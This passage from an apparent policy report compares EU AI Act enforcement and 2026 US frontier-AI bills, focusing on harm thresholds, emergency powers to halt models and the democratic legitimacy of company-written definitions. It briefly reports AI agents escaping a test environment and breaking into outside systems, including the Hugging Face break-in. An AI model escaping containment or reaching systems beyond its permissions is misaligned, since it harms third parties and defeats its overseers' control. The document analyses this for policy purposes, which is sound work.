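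Meta refused to sign the code but had its own safety policy. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework dated 14 July 2025, four days after the code's publication. A company in Meta's position could offer such a document to the AI Office as its alternative means of compliance. If the framework covered only weapons and cyberattacks, though, a gap analysis would show no measures against loss of control or manipulation, and the company would have to explain how it dealt with those risks.

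### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Within a month, the AI Office had used its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

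Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 companies to safety measures, and adds that some of them were Chinese. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

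A request for information is not a finding that a company has done anything wrong. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

By early December 2026, there was no public report that the Commission had rejected any company's risk tiers or acceptance criteria as inadequate. It may have pressed companies for changes in private, since it had not named the ones it had questioned. Four months is also a short time to collect a company's evidence, test it and defend a decision that the company could challenge in court.

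The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets signatories' commitment to make particular people responsible for managing systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for dividing that work between those who manage the risks, those who monitor them and those who check that the system works. An official can verify such an arrangement from a company's records. But to reject a risk tier, the AI Office would have to explain why the company's threshold is wrong, and neither the Act nor the code specifies the right one.

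Latham & Watkins note that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with these duties. The AI Office's first review of the code is due at about the same time.

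## Federal bills proposed by AI companies in 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for one, and by the autumn Anthropic had turned its plan into a draft bill. Two members of the House of Representatives also wrote proposals that summer. Most of these proposals drew on California's SB 53, but the later ones used its harm threshold for a new purpose, to limit when the government could stop a model.

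### OpenAI's blueprint

In its blueprint, published on 2 June, OpenAI asks Congress to build on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and then to preempt state laws that deal with the same risks. The company calls this "reverse federalism" because the states develop and test common rules before Congress adopts them.

The blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Developers would have to evaluate and reduce "severe" risks and publish safety frameworks. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the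 developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term. Khan (2026) pointed this out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She also found no threshold for which developers count as frontier developers, so nobody can tell whether the plan would spare small companies, as OpenAI says it should.

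American laws often leave terms for agencies to define, which can be wise when the science is young. Khan's more serious objection is that CAISI would develop its methods of measurement, in her words, "in conjunction with" the firms it was measuring. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so whoever designs the first tests will largely decide what the terms mean. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons before making a binding rule, but the blueprint doesn't mention this process. Khan expects that without it, the most technically capable participant will have the most influence.

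A practical reason to involve the companies is that they have access to models, methods and staff that the government lacks. Khan accepts this but replies that the government could acquire all three, and that working with the developers is just quicker. She adds that with only about five leading developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those by a new industry of private assessors. The chemical limits of the 1970s are a reason to take her concern seriously, since company toxicologists on the hygienists' committee took charge of the documentation for their own employers' products.

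Congress could displace state law on the day it passed a bill, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests. Until the tests were ready, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and the federal government would have little to enforce in its place.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* followed on 10 June and is more specific about whom it covers. Anthropic (2026) proposes tests of revenue and research spending, along with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is the same as the European threshold and a tenth of California's. Anthropic bases its scope rules on its "current understanding" of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but gives no evidence for the figures. It expects that a capability threshold may be needed later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

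Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those three worse. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of "significant death, injury, or damage". This definition gives no number, but a footnote recommends one in line with SB 53's, which uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Anthropic expects the list of risks to change, but it does not suggest reviewing the harm threshold.

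On whether the government should be able to block a model, Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options. One would let an agency act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports
- the outside evaluator was not qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

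The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Only the fourth ground requires showing that a model is dangerous, so a company that refused to let its evaluator examine one model could be barred from releasing the next, even if the new model was safe.

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic also called for Congress not to preempt state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The framework specifies that the federal rules would have to match or exceed the strongest measures it proposes.

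### The suspension of June 2026

The federal government could already force a model off the market when Anthropic published its framework. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic cut off access to two models two days later, on 12 June, because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

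The restrictions concerned foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking the rules by accident, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Neither account mentions any published level of capability or harm that the models had reached, or any test that Anthropic had to pass to restore access. American Action Forum cites the episode as an example of the uncertainty that companies and governments face without a clear statute.

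The definition in California's SB 53 contains an exact threshold with no published reason for it, whereas in June the government used a drastic power without any published threshold, as far as these accounts show. Even an arbitrary threshold would have let Anthropic argue that its models fell below it. Export controls are meant to restrict foreigners' access, so they can also be the wrong tool for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

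### The two House texts

In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. LawAI describes it as the product of months of negotiation and reports that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

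The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the draft's defined terms. Several also appear in SB 53, such as "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier AI framework", but "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is new. The draft would also have displaced a wide range of state rules on AI development, and DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that these could include the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

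On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, its requirement of a single incident, and most of its wording, but makes a few important changes.

California's SB 53 counts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons, so it can cover a model that helps a criminal gang write malware even if the gang directs every step. SB 53's definition appears not to cover that case. The FRONTIER Act also replaces "expert-level assistance" with a test of whether the assistance was publicly available, which should be somewhat easier to check.

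Its definition of acceptable mitigation is more ambitious. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. California's law has no equivalent test of how much risk is too much. But the definition provides no common unit for benefits and risks, so somebody would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to start an epidemic. For the biggest developers, the bill gives this task to private evaluators. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license them and could revoke a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete.

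The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and have it audited. The licensed evaluators are only for developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It also says the bill closes a loophole in the June draft, which would have let a well-funded company with no revenue train a frontier model without any obligations to the government.

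The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Canary Institute wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the compute threshold instead of raising it. The bill would not let the official change the figure of 50 people.

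### An emergency power

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order deliberately could go to prison.

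In California, the threshold determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose, and no official can use it to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act also uses it to set the limit of an emergency power. House members publicly added this use two months before the date on Anthropic's draft, and the record does not show that a company suggested it.

The word "imminent" is less restrictive in the bill than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the catastrophe itself. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act against a model that could already help with an attack, even if nobody expected an attack for months. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

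The Secretary would also be the only official who could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even the President could not do so. This limit might not have prevented the June suspension, because the government could have said it was enforcing export rules for a different reason. Anthropic could then have argued in court that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

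### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, is dated 29 September. Politico published it on 16 October, after Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require developers to write safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.

But the government could halt a model only by showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's figures. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. California's definition also includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and some crimes a model commits on its own. Mother Jones objects that the draft would leave out AI-powered fraud, which California's definition can cover if a single theft is large enough.

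The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, and the draft bars any other department or official from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the government could probably repeat the June suspension, and the new threshold would not restrict the one power the government is known to have used against Anthropic's models.

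Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to an article by Shakeel Hashim that Stanciuc cites, the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, sets no licensing standards for evaluators, and they could certify themselves.

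Anthropic had warned in its June framework that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Cimino wrote in October that the company was still thinking through how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Bond issuers had the same incentive to choose a lenient agency to rate their debt.

The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would leave state child safety and civil rights laws in place.

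| Text | Harm threshold | Who can stop a model | Harm needed before a developer must report a loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nobody, under this law | Death or bodily injury |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | "Severe risk", undefined | Nobody; CAISI can only evaluate | Not specified |
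| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | "Significant" harm; a footnote recommends California's definition | Left open, with an agency or a court among the options | Death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | California's figures | The Secretary of Commerce | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill (September 2026) | California's figures | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | None mentioned, if the model breaks containment and reaches outside systems |

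### What changes when the threshold limits a power to halt

A threshold chosen for a disclosure law may be wrong for deciding when to halt a model. If a disclosure threshold is too high, the public learns less than it should, but if a threshold for halting a model is too high, nobody may be able to prevent foreseeable deaths. California's legislators had no reason to ask when a model should be stopped, because SB 53 does not let anyone stop one.

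The threshold for halting a model under Anthropic's draft depends on how large the disaster could be, with no minimum probability. If officials were almost certain that a model would help someone kill 40 people next week, they could not ask the judge to halt it. A model with a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people could qualify if the judge thought 1 per cent was enough, even though the expected number of deaths is 10, about a quarter as many. This threshold makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it is a strange limit on an emergency power unless some other law can deal with cases like the first.

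Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, argued that the draft would weaken those other laws. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reaction. Calvin read the preemption provisions as removing state courts' general power to order a company to stop a dangerous activity. He also objected that Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He concluded that the bill would probably leave people less protected than they are now.

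In a reply that thezvi quotes, Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but he agreed that the bar could not be so high that the power was never used. He pointed out that the threshold did not excuse companies from liability and that the draft preserved state common law on liability. This answers part of Calvin's objection, since the families of 40 victims could still sue. It leaves open who could prevent the deaths, because a lawsuit for damages comes after them.

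Cimino also compared the proposed court procedure with the way the government handles urgent dangers at work. The comparison supports going to a judge, since the Labor Department can ask a federal court to stop dangerous work at once. But it doesn't support the numerical threshold, because the workplace law applies even when only one worker is threatened, provided the danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the usual enforcement process could remove it. On his blog, Thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because he considers workplace accidents ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

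That is much closer to the FRONTIER Act, under which the courts generally could not review the Secretary's first order until a final one replaced it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose reaction thezvi also reproduces, calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and says that no other leading developer has gone as far. But he thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways: its emergency power is weaker, and it gives an agency almost no authority to write detailed rules. He thinks even someone who takes safety seriously could have a reason for both choices, because these are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

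Anthropic has some grounds for that fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in being hard to stop, and the draft doesn't show which motive mattered more. Bullock's point is a good argument for giving the decision to a judge who can examine the evidence, but a weaker one for requiring 50 casualties. An official acting in bad faith could claim that 60 people were in danger, and only a judge could expose the exaggeration. The 50-casualty requirement would instead prevent an honest official who expected 40 deaths from acting.

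### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July break-in at Hugging Face fell far below California's harm threshold. According to thezvi, it "would not trigger anything" under the same threshold in Anthropic's draft, but that claim is probably too strong.

Cimino says that Anthropic changed the draft after the summer's incidents to require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. OpenAI's agents did both during an internal test. Anthropic's June framework would have required a developer to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and would have allowed 15 days to do so. The draft would also let a judge halt a company's internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's.

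The FRONTIER Act requires a report of any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this requirement as covering every model that escapes from its test environment. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the Canary Institute wants Congress to settle the point.

Stopping the agents would have been harder under either bill. Both thresholds cover what a model might do next, so the small amount of damage at Hugging Face would not have ruled out stopping them. Commerce could have cited the break-in as evidence that the agents could also disable a hospital network or a payment system. Under Anthropic's draft, it would then have had to convince a judge that such an attack was imminent, which would have been difficult once OpenAI had contained the agents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have ordered a halt first,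 on a preliminary finding.

The incident strengthens the case for separate reporting and halting thresholds. A report takes little effort, so the law can require one for any escape. A halt disrupts the developer and everyone who relies on the model, so it needs stronger evidence. However, both bills require a larger number of victims for a halt, which is not the same as stronger evidence.

Representative Trahan also cited the summer's incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside systems, she called for hearings and wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive.

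### How California's number came back

How the figures got into Anthropic's draft is unusually well documented. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Developers such as Microsoft had adopted similar safety practices voluntarily, and Anthropic wrote that all covered models would now be "legally held to this standard". In June 2026 Anthropic recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote to its framework. The draft bill then used the figures, and when critics objected, Cimino replied that the figures came from California law.

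Anthropic contributed to the California law by supporting the bill. A year later it cited the law as an outside authority, although it had helped to give the law that authority. This is circular, but Anthropic was not simply citing its own number. Its 2023 policy referred to thousands of deaths, and no document shows that it suggested 50 to California's legislators.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Cimino's statement explains why the number is 50. But by October 2026 the same figures appeared in a state law, a bipartisan House bill and a company's draft, so a senator who compared the three might reasonably have assumed that somebody had justified the number. CSIS had noted that lawmakers were taking the shared elements of state laws as inspiration for a federal bill. This is sensible for duties such as publishing a framework, because companies and officials have some experience of how those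 duties work, but no state had tried using the threshold to limit when a model could be halted.

Critics also used Anthropic's June conditions against its draft. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, asked how the company could watch the Hugging Face attack and still think its ideas from June were sufficient. In the same statement, which thezvi reproduces, he argued that the bill was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have displaced any state law.

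Cimino conceded more on preemption than on the threshold. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption provisions to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds but proposed no other figure.

### The position in early December 2026

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. The Senate was working on a separate bill from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) quoted people who considered this bill the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027.

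On 5 November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Under the September draft, Commerce has to show that a catastrophe is imminent. The safety thresholds that Dario Amodei outlined on 30 November would instead require the developer to show that it was safe to continue.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and they could choose a different threshold.

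## Who may decide: the arguments about democratic legitimacy

Anthropic defended the harm threshold in its draft bill by citing California law. Whether a legislature's vote can give a borrowed definition democratic authority depends on what makes a rule legitimate.

Political scientists have argued for decades about who may decide in the European Union, whose institutions make binding rules at some distance from voters. In 1970 Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for accepting a rule. A rule has input legitimacy if the people it affects helped to shape it, usually by electing those who made it, and output legitimacy if it solves the problem it was meant to solve. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which requires the process between input and output to be competent, transparent and accountable, and to give outside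 groups a hearing.

An AI company's definition has input legitimacy if the people at risk, or their representatives, had a say in it. It has throughput legitimacy if outsiders can see how the company chose and revised it, and somebody can hold the company to account. It has output legitimacy if it triggers safeguards early enough to protect people without needlessly keeping useful models from them.

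Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but "oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased" procedure makes people doubt both. She also separates transparency from accountability, which requires a particular body to scrutinise the decision. By that standard, California's publication duty brings transparency but little accountability for a weak framework, while the EU's AI Office comes closer to being such a body.

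### The case for adoption

The argument for using a company's definition has five steps:

1. The people who know most about what a frontier model can do work for the companies that build such models.
2. A legislature that ignores their knowledge will probably draw lines in the wrong places.
3. Companies already follow many of their own rules, so the rules are workable and officials can enforce them at once.
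4. When a legislature votes for a definition, it makes the definition its own, whoever wrote the first draft.
5. A law that uses company definitions can therefore work well without losing its democratic authority.

The first two steps are fairly convincing for capability thresholds, because setting them requires knowledge of the models, but much less convincing for harm thresholds. Nobody needs access to a model to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, and an engineer at OpenAI has no better claim to decide it than anyone else.

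The third step is true, but a rule can be easy to follow because it demands little. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed a former congressional staffer who suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law. They would avoid new compliance costs, while their competitors would have to catch up. The public might still gain if the competitors were more careless, so a selfish motive doesn't prove the rule is bad.

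### The case against

The obvious objection is that AI companies have a conflict of interest. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), this conflict arises without any dishonesty when policymakers who recognise their own ignorance get expertise from the dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI companies also influence the research, which makes it harder for a legislator to find an independent second opinion.

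Giving the job to a public agency doesn't remove self-interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would attract pressure from many groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. This is a good reason to design an agency carefully, but a weaker reason to let a developer define its own duties, because an agency has to deal with several competing interests while a developer can put its own first.

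A company's draft can also narrow the discussion before legislators begin. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She considers this choice defensible, given the catastrophes at stake, but also convenient, because the omitted harms are the ones that impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. A committee could spend months improving the definitions in such a draft without asking why the draft omits those harms.

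The remaining objection is that if legislators can't tell a good threshold from a bad one, they may vote for one without exercising any judgment of their own.

### What is known about corporate influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

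One form of agenda-setting was promoting default standards, and Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. A think-tank executive thought that announcing such policies in effect set the agenda for regulation. California partly confirmed this the next year by making such frameworks compulsory. Wei and colleagues caution that this kind of influence isn't always harmful.

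The numbers reflect what a small group of observers believed before any state had a law on frontier models. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that shut out competitors.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. California's figure of 50 deaths doesn't clearly meet either part of that definition, because nobody has shown that the figure is wrong or that a company supplied it. The capability thresholds under SB 53 do come from companies, but nobody yet knows whether they harm the public interest.

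Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a harsher view and urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories were attempts to shape public discussion, and evasion or disputed readings of existing law. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The count is useful for identifying tactics, but Birhane and colleagues say it does not measure how far capture has gone. It also includes alleged breaches of copyright and labour law, which have little to do with who writes a safety threshold.

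*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, which complicates the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

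These results count against the first premise of the case for adoption, at least if companies are supposed to share what they know. But trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses, so the business figures alone understate the industry's contribution. A company may also describe its own test results without citing anything. Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to federal agencies, not which comments changed a rule. Companies also have other channels, such as testimony and lobbying; according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

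### When a vote counts as a legislature's own judgment

Legislators often enact other people's drafts. Judges, professors and practising lawyers wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many ordinary business transactions, and every American state has enacted most of it. Few people consider American commercial law undemocratic for that reason, so the objection to definitions written by AI companies can't rest on outside authorship alone.

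For a legislature to adopt a company's figures legitimately, it is enough that somebody on the legislature's side has checked them. Members rely on committees, staff and colleagues they trust, and no legislature could pass a tax law if every member had to understand every figure in it.

A majority vote alone is too weak a test of whether a threshold reflects the legislators' judgment. Suppose a company's draft says "500 deaths" instead of "50 deaths" because of a typo, and the bill passes without anyone noticing. Voters could fairly blame the legislators, who had the authority to pass the law, but it would be odd to call the figure of 500 their judgment.

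This example suggests a better test: whether anything the legislators knew or did would probably have led them to change the company's definition if it had been badly wrong. To pass, they would have to know who wrote the definition and what its author stood to gain, compare it with at least one alternative, and be able to give a reason for their choice. If the choice depended on technical claims, they would also need advice from someone who understood those claims and did not depend on the company.

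California's harm threshold has a moderately good claim to democratic legitimacy. Legislators halved the casualty figure during the debate, so they were willing to change it, and they had advice from the governor's expert group. But without a published reason for the final figure, nobody can tell whether they would have recognised a bad one.

The capability thresholds in companies' frameworks fail the test because California's legislators never voted on their wording. A defender of SB 53 could reply that the legislature chose this arrangement deliberately and can end it. That gives the arrangement democratic authority, but not each threshold written under it, because legislators can let companies set thresholds without approving the ones they choose.

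The ratification argument is therefore stronger for static adoption, where legislators can read the text before they vote, than for dynamic adoption, where part of the text hasn't been written yet. This is awkward for its supporters, because the expertise argument supports letting companies update their definitions as models change.

Elections provide another answer, because voters can remove legislators if a definition fails, even if the legislators never checked it. That is an advantage over a company's board, which voters can't remove, but it depends on voters learning about the failure while there is still time to correct it. With a threshold for a catastrophic weapon, the first failure might do too much harm for a later correction to help.

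American courts ask much less of legislatures than this. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that ordinary economic legislation may rest on rational speculation without supporting evidence. Agencies face a stricter standard, as OSHA's defeat over its chemical limits showed. A company's threshold is therefore harder to challenge in court when it appears in a statute than when it appears in an agency's rule.

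### Private power in American law

The best-known limit on private lawmaking comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a 1935 coal law. The law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half of the miners, and the agreement would then bind every mine. The Court found that mine owners had no real choice, because anyone who refused the rules faced a prohibitive tax and lost the right to sell coal to the government.

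The Court struck the arrangement down, objecting that Congress had given power over an unwilling minority to private persons whose interests might conflict with that minority's, rather than to a "presumptively disinterested" official body. *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) reads this as a rule about due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the government, rather than about the separation of powers. On that reading, clearer instructions from Congress would not have been enough, because the coal companies would still have lacked a fair decision-maker.

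Congress tried again with a law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a public commission set them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). It applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy programme. The company could make the calculations because the federal agency kept control of the decisions. Companies can therefore advise on AI definitions, even in great detail, as long as an official has the authority to reject their proposals.

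SB 53 differs from the coal law in *Carter* because a developer's framework binds only that developer. OpenAI cannot use its thresholds to restrict Anthropic. In *Carter*, the concern was that coal producers could be too hard on their competitors. The problem with SB 53 is almost the reverse, because an AI developer can be too lenient with itself. This endangers the public, and *Carter* offers them little help.

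### Who can read a private rule

Federal agencies often give legal force to a private text by citing it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. The text must be "reasonably available" to the people affected, and the Office of the Federal Register must approve it. Each approval covers only one edition, so an agency could not use this procedure to adopt an AI company's framework and its future revisions.

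Many private standards cost money to read, and legal scholars have long argued over this. Peter Strauss of Columbia Law School argued in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013) against making people buy the text of rules that bind them. In *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014), Nina Mendelson of the University of Michigan emphasised that the people a rule protects need to read it too, because otherwise they can't judge whether it protects them well enough or ask for a better one.

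Emily Bremer, who had studied the practice for a federal advisory agency, defended a more cautious approach in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013). She preferred agencies to negotiate access to standards with the organisations that publish them. These organisations pay for much of their work by selling copies, so if the government made every incorporated standard free, it might lose their help or have to pay for the work itself.

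The courts have moved towards open access. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a man could post a town's building code online even though a private organisation had written it. In 2023, another appeals court ruled that a nonprofit, Public.Resource.Org, could post standards incorporated into law for free because this was fair use under copyright law.

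Companies publish their safety frameworks online for free, so price is hardly an issue. Mendelson's argument still applies to the passages that SB 53 lets a company redact. Some of them may be too dangerous to publish, but then people at risk can't assess part of the rule meant to protect them, and the copyright rulings give them no right to see it.

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

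European law gives private standards a more official role. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard written by the European Committee for Standardization, a private body. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. The Commission had requested the standard and published a reference to it, and products that met it gained a legal advantage.

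Eight years later, Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know won a case about access to such standards. They had asked the Commission for four, mostly on toy safety, and it had refused to release them to protect commercial interests, including copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know what a standard requires to check whether a product meets the law.

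A future harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models would clearly fall under both rulings. The EU's Code of Practice is not a harmonised standard, but the reasoning in *James Elliott* might extend to it because the AI Office organised the drafting and compliance brings legal advantages. The reasoning fits much less well with the risk tiers that each company writes under the code, because the Commission did not request their specific wording and each company's tiers apply only to that company.

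Under *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), European institutions may not give private bodies broad discretion. The ruling could become relevant if the AI Office accepted whatever level of risk a company chose. The Office has the power to disagree, so letting companies choose is probably lawful as long as the Office actually reviews their choices.

| AI rule or definition | Do limits on private delegation apply? | Do the access rulings help the public? |
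|---|---|---|
| California's harm threshold | No, because the legislature enacted it | No need, because the statute is public |
| A company's framework under SB 53 | Probably not, because it binds only that company | Not with redacted passages |
| A company's draft bill | No, because only Congress can enact it | No need once Congress publishes the bill |
| Private evaluators under the FRONTIER Act | Possibly, because they would judge other companies' models; federal control over them would matter | Unclear for their methods |
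| The EU's Code of Practice | Probably not a problem, because the AI Office assesses the code | No need, because the code is free |
| A company's risk tiers under the EU code | Perhaps, if the AI Office stopped reviewing them | Probably not, because the 2024 case concerned harmonised standards |
| A future EU harmonised standard for AI models | Less of a concern if the Commission keeps control | Yes |

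These doctrines offer the least protection where companies have the most control over the definition. Judges developed them for cases where private groups made rules for others, or where people had to pay to read private texts. The doctrines do not give the public a general right to stop a company from setting weak rules for itself.

### What the public wants

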